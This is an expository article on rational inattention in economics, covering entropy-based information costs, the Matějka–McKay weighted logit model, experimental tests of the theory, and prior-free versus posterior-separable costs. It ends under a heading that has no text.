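# Rational inattention in games and auctions: choosing what to learn before acting

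## Beliefs, signals and the cost of learning

Rational inattention is an economic theory of how people choose what to learn before they act. Learning takes time, money or mental effort, so people learn only some things and decide with partial knowledge. The economist Christopher Sims proposed the idea in papers published in 1998 and 2003 to explain why people respond so slowly to economic news. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay solved the model for choices among separate options in 2015, and economists have since used it to study bargaining, joint investment, pricing and auctions.

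The people in these models reason without error and are limited only in what they take in. In *Rational Inattention*, a survey of the field, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) defend the assumption of error-free reasoning as an "as-if" description that suits repeated decisions, such as those of a personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day and knows which lines to look at. They concede that it suits quick one-time decisions less well, such as where to look when the car ahead bursts a tyre and spins. Someone who bids for a house once in ten years is probably between these two cases.

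Much depends on how the modeller defines the cost of information, and above all on whether the cost of the same piece of information changes with the learner's initial beliefs.

### From prior to posterior

The state is the unknown fact that determines payoffs, such as whether a used car is sound. A person's prior is the set of probabilities they give to the possible states before learning anything. An experiment is a rule that gives the chance of each signal in each state. Job interviews and glances at a review are both experiments in this sense. Liang's (2022) lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, give the example of a drug that cures a patient with probability 3/4 if the drug is good and 1/4 if it is bad. One patient's recovery is then a signal about the drug. The experiment doesn't include the prior probability that the drug is good, so it is the same for people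 with different priors.

The posterior is what the person believes after seeing the signal. Bayes' rule gives it:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / P(signal)

Suppose 1% of people have a medical condition, and a test for it gives the right answer 95% of the time for the sick and the healthy alike. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and 95 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 test positive too. So the probability that someone who tests positive is ill is 95/590, or about 16%. It is this low because the prior odds of being ill are only 1 to 99. As Liang points out, people are tempted to infer a much higher probability, because a positive result is 19 times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one.

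In every experiment, the average of the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the prior. Someone who expected the news to raise their belief on average should have raised it already. In the same example, a positive result occurs 5.9% of the time and raises the belief to 16%, while a negative result occurs 94.1% of the time and lowers it to about 0.05%, so the weighted average is the prior of 1%.

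Conversely, any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can come from some experiment, and modellers rely heavily on this fact. Suppose a buyer thinks a car is faulty with probability 1/3 and would like to end up either certain that it is sound or exactly undecided. A fault probability of 0 one time in three and 1/2 two times in three averages to 1/3, so a suitable experiment exists. Here it is a warning light that always comes on in a faulty car and comes on half the time in a sound one. An economist can therefore let the person choose posteriors directly, with the average as the only constraint, instead of searching through every conceivable test. Flexible learning means the freedom to choose any experiment.

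### When one experiment beats another

Suppose two states are equally likely and a signal is right 3/4 of the time. Two independent draws of that signal are at least as good as one, since anyone who has two can ignore the second. Statisticians call the single draw a garbling of the pair, meaning that it can be produced by adding noise to the pair or discarding part of it. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell 1951) gave the ranking now named after Blackwell, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell 1953) extended the equivalence behind it beyond experiments with finitely many outcomes. In the form that Liang proves, experiment A is more informative than experiment B if B is a garbling of A, and this holds exactly when A is worth at least as much as B in every decision problem and for every prior. It also holds exactly when the posteriors from A are a spread-out version of the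 posteriors from B.

Extra information sometimes adds no value. Suppose the person guesses the state and earns 1 for a correct guess. With one draw, the guess is right 75% of the time. With two draws, the signals agree 5/8 of the time, and the guess is then right 90% of the time. When they disagree, they cancel out and the guess is right half the time. The overall chance of a correct guess is therefore 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 75%, the same as with one draw. The second draw changes the person's beliefs but does not raise expected earnings, so a person who had to pay for it would not take it.

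Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. For example, suppose fruit may be unripe, ripe or rotten, and one test identifies the rotten fruit while another identifies the unripe fruit. Someone deciding what to throw away wants the first test and someone deciding what to leave on the shelf wants the second, and neither test is a garbled form of the other. A model of costly learning must assign a cost to every experiment, but Blackwell's order provides only a check on those costs, which is that a more informative experiment should not cost less.

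### Entropy as a price

The usual number comes from entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for the engineering of communication. For a belief p over states θ, it is

H(p) = −Σ p(θ) ln p(θ)

Entropy is zero when the person is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. The entropy cost of an experiment is λ times the expected fall in entropy:

cost = λ × [H(prior) − expected H(posterior)]

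The term in square brackets is the mutual information between the state and the signal. Some papers call the whole expression a mutual information cost or Shannon cost. The unit cost of information, written λ here and k in some papers, converts a reduction in entropy into payoff units.

With two equally likely states, the prior has entropy ln 2, about 0.693. If a signal is right 80% of the time in either state, the person ends up 80% sure of one state whichever signal arrives, and the entropy of that belief is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, about 0.500. The signal costs λ times the difference, or 0.193λ. (These entropies are in natural units, from the natural logarithm. With base-2 logarithms, the same difference is 0.278 bits.) The table below applies the same calculation to other accuracies, and its last column adds the gain for a person who earns 1 for guessing the state correctly.

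| Signal is right | Entropy cost | Gain over guessing blind |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.020λ | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.193λ | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.368λ | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.637λ | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.693λ | 0.50 |

Vague information costs very little, but accuracy becomes more costly to improve as it approaches 100%. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% costs 0.020λ, while raising it from 90% to 99% costs 0.269λ for a slightly smaller gain. The cost curve becomes vertical at 100%, so in this problem anyone with a positive λ stops short of certainty and accepts some mistakes, because removing them would cost more than it is worth.

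Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, interpret the entropy cost in terms of yes-or-no questions. If a person learns by asking such questions and each has the same fixed cost, the entropy cost is proportional to the expected number of questions. The 80% signal takes 0.278 of a question, which makes sense only as an average over many repetitions. Maćkowiak and colleagues add that entropy is convenient to work with and follows from a short list of axioms. The distinctive axiom is that learning the state in one step gives as much information as learning first which group of states it belongs to and then which member of the group it is.

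The yes-or-no interpretation also shows where the measure may fail. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the states, so telling 49 balls from 51 costs as much as telling 10 from 90. Maćkowiak and colleagues acknowledge that the close comparison is far harder for anyone who has to look at the balls. They think entropy fits better when the person can ask somebody knowledgeable which colour has more balls.

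Suppose a drug company runs a clinical trial, a firm asks a focus group to choose between two packages, and someone steps outside to see whether it is raining. If the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand, each of these yields exactly one bit. But Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, argued that it is not useful to treat all three as using the same amount of a limited capacity for information. On this view, bits measure the work of absorbing facts that are already available, and they are a poor guide to the cost of producing new ones. This seriously limits how far the entropy cost can be applied to a bidder who hires a surveyor.

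Economists have a wider class to fall back on. A posterior-separable cost takes some convex function c of beliefs and charges its expected increase:

cost = expected c(posterior) − c(prior)

Setting c equal to −λH gives the entropy cost. Setting it to minus the variance of the belief makes the cost the expected fall in variance. For a state worth 0 or 1 and an even prior, the 80% signal lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.16, so it costs 36% as much as learning the state with certainty. Under the entropy cost, the figure is 28%. Because c is convex and posteriors average to the prior, no experiment has a negative cost and a more informative one never costs less, so the class passes Blackwell's check.

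Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017) introduced this family in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, and most research on rational inattention has centred on it, according to *Modeling information acquisition* (2025). Terminology varies. Liang calls costs of the form above "uniformly" posterior separable and uses "posterior separable" for a broader class in which the function itself may change with the prior. Even in the strict form, the prior enters the formula, so the cost of a fixed experiment generally depends on the learner's prior, unlike a prior-free cost, which depends only on the experiment.

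### Where the approach came from

The idea that information is costly predates Sims. Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) made statistics a theory of choosing actions under uncertainty. Wald also studied a statistician who pays for each further observation and decides when to stop. Economists later modeled costly information but usually fixed the form of the signal. In some models, an investor could pay to see an asset's return or stay ignorant. In others, a decision maker could make a bell-shaped signal more precise but not change its shape.

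In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) started instead from the engineering idea of a channel with a finite capacity for carrying information. He let actions depend on observations only through such a channel, and showed that this limit could account for much of the sluggish behaviour that economists had explained with adjustment costs. His model sets a fixed limit on information. Most later papers instead subtract λ from the payoff for each unit of information, which lets a person learn more when more is at stake.

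In 2005 Sims complained that several followers still assumed normally distributed uncertainty where their own models gave no reason for it. The point of the approach was that people choose "the nature, not just the quantity" of their uncertainty. Luo and Young (2014), in *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention*, compared a model that fixes the noise in the signal with one that fixes the capacity, and found different implications for policy and asset prices. *The Indirect Cost of Information* (2018) returns to Wald's sampler, building on a proof by Morris and Strack that when someone samples normally distributed signals one after another and stops when ready, the total cost is posterior-separable.

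### What a game adds

So far the state has been a fact of nature. In a game, each player's payoff depends on what others do, and the state may be another player's move. The standard prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. When learning is costly, a strategy includes both the choice of experiment and the rule for acting on its signals.

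Some models of games take the prior as given. In *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025), players start with beliefs about a random shock to payoffs and incur an entropy cost to learn about it. When the unknown is another player's choice, the equilibrium prior comes only from that player's strategy. Suppose a seller ships either a good item or a bad one, and a buyer can inspect it before paying. If the seller ships a good item 90% of the time, the buyer's prior in equilibrium is also 90%. As Maćkowiak and colleagues note, rational inattention theory still applies when a person choosing alone has a mistaken prior. Nash equilibrium is stricter because it requires each player's expectations about the others to be right.

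Under the entropy cost, the cost of the buyer's inspection therefore depends on how often the seller ships bad items. An inspection that is right 80% of the time costs 0.193λ when good and bad items are equally likely, and about 0.073λ when 90% are good. If the buyer responds by inspecting differently, the seller may want to ship bad items more or less often, which changes the prior and the inspection cost again, so the modeller has to solve for the buyer's and seller's strategies together.

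In the extreme case, the seller always ships good items. A bad item is then an off-path event, meaning it has probability zero if everyone follows the equilibrium. The buyer's prior has no entropy left to remove, so the 80% inspection costs nothing. The buyer also learns nothing from it, since Bayes' rule leaves a prior of 1 at 1 whichever result comes up. The buyer therefore pays in full regardless of the result, and a seller who can make bad items more cheaply than good ones will start shipping them. So with this inspection, there is no equilibrium in which the seller always ships good items.

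## One person choosing among options: the Matějka–McKay model

A commuter choosing between a bus and a train has an easier problem than a buyer inspecting goods, because the seller may react to the buyer, but the bus's speed doesn't depend on what the commuter learns. Suppose the train is certain to be worth 0.5, and the bus is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow. The commuter can check the timetable or ask other passengers, at a unit cost λ of 0.5. This is a small version of an example in Matějka and McKay.

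In general, the person has N options, and the state is the list of the options' payoffs, v = (v_1, ..., v_N). The person starts with a prior over such lists, chooses any experiment and incurs the entropy cost. They see a signal, update by Bayes' rule and take the option with the highest expected payoff. They know which options exist and are unsure only of what each one is worth.

### One signal for each option

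Suppose two of the answers the commuter might hear both lead them to take the bus. One leaves the commuter 90% sure that the bus is fast, the other leaves them 60% sure, and the two are equally likely. If the commuter instead heard only "take the bus" in both cases, they would be 75% sure. They would still take the bus on exactly the same occasions, so their payoff before the information cost would be the same. But the information cost would be lower, because the two separate beliefs have an average entropy of 0.499 and the merged belief has an entropy of 0.562. Merging the answers saves 0.063λ on average each time one of them comes up.

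The argument works for any two signals that lead to the same option, since a blend of two different beliefs always has more entropy than the average entropy of the two. An optimal plan therefore has at most one signal per option, and each signal amounts to a recommendation to choose that option.

So the person is really choosing how often to take each option in each state. Write P_i(v) for the probability of taking option i when the payoffs are v, and p_i for the average of that probability over all states, weighted by the prior. Mutual information is symmetric: the recommendation reduces uncertainty about the state by exactly as much as the state reduces uncertainty about the recommendation. The cost then depends on choices alone:

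cost = λ × [−Σ p_i ln p_i + E Σ P_i(v) ln P_i(v)]

Here E is the average over states under the prior. Someone who behaves the same way in every state pays nothing.

### The choice rule

The person maximises the expected payoff, E Σ P_i(v) v_i, minus this cost. Consider a small increase in the chance of taking option i in state v. Per unit of probability, it adds v_i to the payoff and λ ln(P_i(v)/p_i) to the cost, so it costs more to depart further from one's average behaviour. The extra probability has to come from some other option in the same state. At the optimum no such shift is worth making, which means that v_i − λ ln(P_i(v)/p_i) has the same value for every option in use. Call that value μ(v) and rearrange:

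P_i(v) = p_i e^((v_i − μ(v))/λ)

The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, and this determines μ(v). The result is

P_i(v) = p_i e^(v_i/λ) / Σ_j p_j e^(v_j/λ)

Without the weights p_i, this is the multinomial logit formula, which economists routinely fit to data on choices of transport, products and candidates. The prior affects choices only through the weights. Each weight has the same effect as adding λ ln p_i to the option's payoff, so an option that looked good beforehand is more likely to be chosen, even in states where its payoff is low. As λ approaches zero, the person almost always finds the best option. If λ is very high, they learn nothing and choose whatever looked best at the start.

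The weights are themselves part of the plan, so the formula is not yet a full solution. Putting it back into the objective leaves a smaller problem, which is to choose non-negative weights that sum to 1 and maximise

E [λ ln Σ_i p_i e^(v_i/λ)]

At the solution, the average over states of e^(v_i/λ) / Σ_j p_j e^(v_j/λ) equals 1 for every option i in use and is at most 1 for every unused option. The person has to find only the N weights p_j, whereas the original problem required a probability for every option in every state. There is no general formula for the weights, but they are easy to compute because the objective is concave.

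Ordinary logit results when the person cannot tell the options apart beforehand. Formally, swapping the options' labels must leave the prior unchanged, and the payoffs must differ with positive probability. If unequal weights were optimal, the same weights with the labels swapped would be optimal too, but Matějka and McKay prove that the solution is unique in this case. So every weight is 1/N, and the weights cancel. The rule doesn't depend on the rest of the prior either, so a person choosing among unmarked boxes follows the same logit rule whether the boxes are mostly good or mostly bad.

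The formula also holds if the total cost depends differently on the quantity of information. If the person has a fixed capacity, as in Sims's original model, λ is the marginal value of capacity. But λ then changes from one problem to the next, so the two versions can predict different changes in behaviour when stakes or priors change.

### What a new prior changes

When the bus is equally likely to be fast or slow, the condition on the weights holds with a weight of 0.5 each on the bus and the train. The commuter then takes a fast bus with probability e²/(e² + e) = 0.731 and a slow one with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.269. The enquiry raises the expected payoff by 0.116 compared with guessing and has an information cost of 0.055, so the net gain is about 0.06.

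The table repeats the calculation for other priors.

| Prior chance of a fast bus | Takes bus if fast | Takes bus if slow | Belief that bus is fast when taking bus | Belief that bus is fast when taking train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.164 | 0.026 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.6 | 0.873 | 0.482 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.7 | 0.974 | 0.836 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
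| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | – |

The two posteriors are the same for all priors between 0.269 and 0.731, but the commuter's behaviour changes a great deal within that range because a more optimistic commuter reaches the higher posterior more often. This happens 72% of the time with a prior of 0.6, compared with 50% with an even prior. Outside that range, the commuter gathers no information. Someone who is already 80% sure that the bus is fast, for example, has too little doubt for learning more to be worthwhile.

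Caplin and colleagues call this property locally invariant posteriors. To see where it comes from, divide the choice rule for the bus by the rule for the train and apply Bayes' rule. The prior cancels. In the fast state, what remains is

P(fast | bus) / P(fast | train) = e^((1 − 0.5)/λ) = e

The corresponding ratio for the slow state is 1/e. The only solution to these two equations is 0.731 and 0.269, and neither equation contains the prior.

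The property extends beyond entropy to every posterior-separable cost in the strict form, where the convex function c is the same at all priors. The net value of a posterior is the expected payoff of the best option at that belief minus c. The person chooses posteriors that average to the prior and give the highest average net value. On a graph of net value against the chance of a fast bus, the best plan is the line segment that joins two points on the curve and is highest at the prior. The same segment is best for every prior between its endpoints. For priors outside the endpoints, no segment is higher than the curve, so the person does best to learn nothing.

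The posteriors stay the same only because the commuter chooses a different experiment at each prior. When the bus is slow, the chosen experiment leads the commuter to take it 27% of the time with a prior of 0.5 and 48% of the time with a prior of 0.6. If the cost of an experiment does not depend on the prior, the posteriors generally change with the prior.

### Options that drop out

At a prior of 0.8 the commuter never takes the train, even though the train is better one time in five. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) showed in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* that such exclusions are a general feature of the model. Rationally inattentive people form a consideration set, the subset of options they might choose, and this set depends on the prior as well as the payoffs.

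An option can drop out even when the person still learns before choosing. Suppose there are two buses, red and blue, each fast with probability 1/2, and the train is still worth 0.5. If the correlation between the buses' speeds is −0.25, both are slow 19% of the time, and the train is then the best choice. But when λ is 0.5, the condition on the weights gives the train a weight of zero, as it does for any correlation below about −0.21. One of the buses is usually fast, so the commuter uses all their attention to find out which.

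*Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014), by contrast, gives each option its own fixed chance of being noticed. A commuter in that model might overlook the train, and would be just as likely to overlook it if it became much more valuable. In the rational inattention model, a large enough improvement in the train always leads the commuter to consider it again.

With flexible learning and an entropy cost, improving an option also never makes the person choose it less often, though this can happen with a fixed signal. Matějka and McKay give an example with two equally likely states, in which option 1 pays −2 or 4 and option 2 pays 0 or −2. The person sees option 2's payoff with noise of less than 1 in either direction, which is accurate enough to reveal the state, so they take each option half the time. If option 2 improves to pay 0 in both states, the signal no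 longer reveals the state, and the person always takes option 1 because it is better on average.

### Debreu's buses and the older foundations of logit

Economists had two standard justifications for logit before this one. In the random utility account, a person evaluates each option i as v_i + ε_i, where ε_i is random noise, and chooses the option with the highest total. The choice probabilities are logit if the noise terms are independent and follow the extreme value distribution. Matějka and McKay point out that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the noise would have that distribution.

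In 1959, Duncan Luce instead proposed an axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ratio between the chances of choosing x and y to be the same in every set of options that contains both. Gérard Debreu objected the following year with an argument that economists now illustrate with buses. Suppose someone takes the bus half the time and the train half the time, and the company adds a second bus that differs only in colour. Luce's axiom then gives each of the three vehicles a probability of 1/3, which implausibly lowers the chance of taking the train from 1/2.

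If a rationally inattentive commuter knows that two buses are equally fast, adding the second bus doesn't change how often the commuter takes a bus. The two buses have the same payoff in every state, so only the sum of their weights matters in the choice rule, and the best sum is the weight that the single bus had before. With an even prior, the commuter still takes a bus 73% of the time when the buses are fast, whereas ordinary logit would raise that to 84%.

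Adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen. In the example with one bus and a prior of 0.2, the commuter takes the train without investigating. Now suppose there is a third option, worth 2 if the bus is slow and −2 if it is fast. This option is very attractive, but choosing it when the bus is fast would lead to a large loss, so the commuter investigates. With λ = 0.5, they take the bus 99% of the time when it is fast, whereas before they never took it. No random utility model can produce this increase if people's evaluations of the existing options stay the same, because a new option can then only take choices away from them.

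Matějka and McKay replace Luce's axiom with two weaker ones, which compare states and leave the set of options fixed. They illustrate them with a person choosing among three options that give different prizes in different states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | mug | pen | nothing |
| Option 2 | mug | pen | pen |
| Option 3 | nothing | T-shirt | T-shirt |

One axiom covers pairs of options whose prizes stay the same from state to state. Option 2 gives a pen and option 3 a T-shirt in both state 2 and state 3, so the ratio of their probabilities must be the same in both states, even though option 1 becomes worthless in state 3. The other axiom covers pairs of options that give the same prize as each other in each state. Options 1 and 2 both give a mug in state 1 and a pen in state 2, so the ratio of their probabilities must be the same in these two states.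 That ratio can differ from 1 because the person may have expected more from option 1 beforehand, whereas Luce's axiom would make it 1. Provided the person sometimes takes at least three of the options, the two axioms hold exactly when the choices follow the weighted logit rule for some set of weights and payoffs.

### How far the equivalence with random utility goes

Random utility models can still reproduce rationally inattentive choices as long as the prior and the set of options stay fixed. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) extend the match between entropy and logit to noise of almost any form, including noise correlated across options. For each set of choice probabilities, they calculate the average noise term of the option the person chooses. This average is the Shannon entropy of the probabilities when the noise is logit, and a different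 function, which they call a generalised entropy, when it is not. A rationally inattentive person whose information cost uses this function in place of Shannon entropy makes the same choices as the random utility model.

Their example is a consumer choosing among a pineapple, a mango and a cheesecake. When the pineapple's value falls from 1 to 0.9, its share falls from 27% to 20%. The mango gains six percentage points and the cheesecake only one. The entropy cost cannot produce this pattern, because it keeps the ratio between mango and cheesecake constant when their payoffs don't change. A generalised entropy derived from nested logit, a random utility model that groups similar options together, can produce it. But the cost then depends on which option is which, and the argument for one signal per option fails. Fosgerau and colleagues therefore let the person choose the probabilities directly,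 which makes it harder to interpret the cost as coming from learning about the state. *Modeling information acquisition* derives nested logit differently, using a family of information costs that are built from a convex function f and include mutual information.

The published version, *Discrete choice and rational inattention* (2020), limits the equivalence to a given prior. The matching random utility model represents the prior as a constant added to each option's utility, so a new prior generally requires new constants. In the bus example, ordinary logit describes the commuter perfectly at an even prior, but at a prior of 0.6 it needs a bonus of 0.46 for the bus. An economist who estimated the model at the even prior and took the result to be the commuter's fixed tastes would still predict choice probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269 after the actual ones had changed to 0.873 and 0.482.

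The logit rule has another weakness when people are unsure about themselves as well as the options. Engh (2026), in *Inattention to States and Characteristics*, considers a person choosing between a high-coverage and a low-coverage insurance contract without knowing which is which. The right contract depends on whether the person is a high or a low risk. In the standard model, a recommendation has the same information cost for someone who already knows their own risk as for someone who doesn't, and the two behave identically. Engh adds a second information cost, so that there is a cost to learning about the contracts and a cost to learning about one's own risk. Choices again follow a weighted logit, in which people choose a type of contract more often if it is common in the market. Engh's model also gives a single prediction in cases where the original model allows several.

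### Tests on individuals

Dean and Neligh (2023) tested these predictions in the laboratory in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. The working version (Dean and Neligh, 2017) reports four experiments with students from New York University and Columbia. In most of the tasks, a screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and the best action depended on how many were red. Subjects knew the prior. They had no time limit and paid no fee, so anyone willing to count could be right every time. Very few counted, and the mistakes made by the rest show what attention was worth to them.

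Dean and Neligh tested whether adding an option can make people choose an existing one more often. Subjects saw a screen with either 49 or 51 red balls, each equally likely. Each point they earned gave them a one-percentage-point chance of a $20 prize. They could take a safe 50 points or a risky option that paid slightly more with 51 red balls (52 or 55 points) and clearly less with 49 (30 or 40). The experimenters then added a third option that paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. Across the 28 subjects, the share choosing the original risky option when there were 51 red balls rose from 28% to 56%. This is good evidence against random utility models with fixed attention.

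The entropy cost predicted accuracy poorly when rewards changed. Another 52 subjects had to judge whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, this time for points towards a $40 prize. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, with 50 rounds at each level. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. Under the entropy cost, a person who earns r for a correct answer is right with probability e^(r/λ)/(1 + e^(r/λ)), and no single λ comes close to matching both figures. Accuracy of 67% for 5 points implies a λ of about 7 points, which predicts more than 99% accuracy for 40 points. Accuracy of 75% for 95 points implies a λ of about 86, which predicts only 51% accuracy for 5 points.

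Averages exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the average accuracy of people with different values of λ rises more slowly with the reward than a single λ would suggest. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared pairs of reward levels within each subject. Of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the entropy cost predicts in 66 and faster in 8. Yet 81% of subjects did not significantly violate rational inattention with some cost function, although this test is easy to pass because it mainly requires that accuracy not fall as the reward rises.

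The entropy cost also implies that people do equally well in all states with the same payoffs. But when the number of red balls could vary widely and subjects had to say whether it was above or below the midpoint, their accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each ball of distance from the midpoint. In a separate task, subjects looked at a grid of letters and had to say whether the most frequent one came before or after N in the alphabet, and its distance from N made no difference to their accuracy. The entropy cost thus predicts behavior reasonably well when the states have no natural closeness, and badly when people have to judge a quantity by eye.

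Dean and Neligh found mixed support for locally invariant posteriors. In their experiment, 54 subjects could earn $10 for correctly judging whether there were 47 or 53 red balls, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85 that there were 47. Dean and Neligh estimated each subject's posteriors from their choices at the even prior. Subjects whose higher posterior was below the new prior should have stopped learning and always chosen the likelier answer. Only about 30% of them did, compared with few of the other subjects. Those who should have continued learning kept roughly the same posteriors when the prior moved to 0.6. At 0.75 and 0.85, their posteriors shifted, so that when they chose the less likely answer, they were right less often than at the even prior. Invariance also fails in a laboratory market where sellers' choices determine the buyers' prior.

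### Costs that fit better

Dean and Neligh fitted a posterior-separable cost with one extra parameter, ρ. For two states, the second derivative of its convex function at belief q is proportional to q^(−ρ) + (1 − q)^(−ρ). Setting ρ = 1 gives entropy, and a higher ρ makes the cost rise more steeply as the person approaches certainty. This cost fitted the reward data better than entropy did, even after a standard penalty for the extra parameter. Matching the average accuracies of 67% and 75% requires a ρ of about 11.6, far above the entropy value of 1.

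To account for the difficulty of close comparisons, Dean and Neligh (2018) borrowed an idea from Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford, who group states into overlapping neighbourhoods. The cost of telling two states apart then depends on how many neighbourhoods they share. Models that combined neighbourhoods with either a generalised entropy or a nonlinear function of mutual information fit the full data best.

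In the 2022 published version of their paper, Caplin and colleagues show that, within the posterior-separable class, posteriors are locally invariant exactly when the convex function is the same at every prior. A separate axiom, Only Payoffs Matter, requires learning to depend only on uncertainty about payoffs. Entropy is the only cost in the class that satisfies both conditions. Dropping Only Payoffs Matter while keeping invariance lets some states be harder to distinguish than others and allows a slower response to rewards, but the posteriors still cannot move with the prior. To fit the shifts at 0.75 and 0.85, the modeller has to drop invariance too. A cost that is a nonlinear function of mutual information does this, because the marginal cost of information then depends on how much the person is already learning.

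Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, derived conditions for testing whether choices fit any posterior-separable cost and applied them to experimental data. The assumption of posterior separability was convincing in some situations but not in others, and Denti proposed a more general cost to account for some of the failures.

Models that use any of these costs assume that people allocate their attention optimally, but newer tests cast doubt on this. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) measured how much subjects would pay to make a task less demanding. Subjects would pay more when accuracy earned more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly understood their own attention costs. Experience and feedback did not always correct this mistake.

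Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, studied millions of online chess moves. Thinking longer improves the current move but leaves less time for later ones. Highly skilled players balanced these two effects at the margin, as the theory requires. Weaker players spent too long on their moves, and having less time on the clock pushed players further from the optimum.

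## The same test under different priors: two families of cost

Dean and Neligh's subjects shifted their posteriors when the prior moved far enough from even, which no posterior-separable cost in the strict form allows. Under such cost functions, the cost of the same test generally changes with the learner's beliefs. Many real costs don't vary this way, and another family of models assumes a fixed cost for each test.

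The table compares the cost of the signal that is right 80% of the time in either state for three people, who give the first state prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The last column shows a cost that does not depend on the prior, scaled to equal the entropy cost at a prior of 0.5.

| Prior | Posterior after a favourable result | Posterior after an unfavourable result | Entropy cost | Prior-free cost |
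|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.193λ | 0.193λ |
| 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.692 | 0.073λ | 0.193λ |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.008λ | 0.193λ |

The entropy cost falls by a factor of about 23 from the first row to the last, although the test is the same, because someone who is already 99% sure has little uncertainty for it to remove.

### Fees, effort and hours

A worried patient and a confident one pay a laboratory the same £40 for a blood test, so a prior-free cost is the natural way to model a fee.

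The entropy cost makes more sense when somebody already knows the answer and the effort is in taking it in. Suppose a manager wants to know which of 100 machines are working, and each works independently with probability 0.99. A foreman who knows can answer questions about many machines at once, such as whether the first fifty are all working. With well-chosen questions, the manager needs only eight or nine yes-or-no answers on average, compared with 100 if each machine were as likely to be broken as not. The manager saves effort by fitting the questions to the prior, but an engineer who has to open up every machine can't save effort this way.

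Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *The Cost of Information*, illustrate the same distinction with the example of a newspaper. Rational inattention describes the reader's effort to absorb the news, while their own prior-free cost describes what the newspaper spends to gather it.

The hours spent reading sometimes depend on the reader's prior. Reading a report from start to finish takes the same time whatever the reader expects. But a reader who stops once convinced will usually stop sooner if they were nearly convinced at the start.

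Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2021) argue in *Experimental Cost of Information* that prior-free costs may suit attention as well as the production of information. How closely someone attends to a report is also an experiment, they write, and it can have its own psychological cost. They treat how well prior-free costs describe either activity as an empirical question.

For a person choosing alone, the difference may be small, because a test that barely moves beliefs is also worth little. At a prior of 0.9, an unfavourable result still leaves the person 69% sure of the first state, so they would ignore it if they only had to guess the state. The difference matters more in games such as bargaining, where the other player's behaviour sets the prior.

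### Which costs can come from a list of prices

Suppose every experiment has a cost, and a person who wants a particular set of posteriors chooses the least costly experiment that takes their prior to those posteriors. The costs of experiments then imply a cost for every set of posteriors. Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2022) show that many of the costs economists assign to posteriors cannot be derived in this way.

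The working version gives the exact condition for a person who performs one experiment and whose prior gives every state some probability. A cost on posteriors can come from a price list if and only if it assigns the same cost to any two sets of posteriors that the same experiment produces from different priors. In the table above, the 80% test produces posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2 from one prior and 0.973 and 0.692 from another. The entropy cost is 0.193λ for the first pair and 0.073λ for the second, so it fails the condition.

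Rescaling can't fix this. Under a price list, a test has the same price at every prior, so if the price approaches zero as the prior approaches certainty, it must be zero at every prior. This holds for every test, so the only cost that comes from a price list and vanishes near certainty is zero for all tests. The argument rules out every strict-form posterior-separable cost with a bounded convex function, including the expected falls in entropy and variance.

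One objection is that people can learn in stages. Suppose a glance under the bonnet is free, reveals half of all faults and never raises a false alarm, while a full inspection costs £100 and shows for certain whether the car is faulty. A buyer who wants to be certain looks first and pays for the inspection only if the glance shows nothing. If the car is faulty with probability π, the expected cost is 100(1 − π/2) pounds, which is £95 when π is 0.1 and £55 when it is 0.9. The expected total cost can therefore depend on the prior even when the price of each step doesn't. This example is adapted from one that Denti and colleagues use to show that their one-step condition is too strict for a sequence of tests.

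But the total still can't fall to zero as the buyer's prior approaches certainty. Denti and colleagues prove this in their online appendix by showing how a buyer could exploit such a cost. Suppose that learning the state for certain became almost free for buyers who were nearly sure that the car was sound. Then some procedure would reveal the state at a tiny expected cost when the car is sound, say £0.0001. A buyer with an even prior could start this procedure and abandon it if the probability that the car is sound fell below 1%. By Bayes' rule, any history that leaves this probability above 1% is at most 50 times as likely overall as it is for a sound car. The expected cost is therefore at most 50 × £0.0001, or half a penny, and the buyer ends up either certain of the state or at least 99% sure that the car is faulty. Repeating the argument with an ever smaller cost and cutoff would make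 information free at the even prior too.

### Pricing every test at one reference prior

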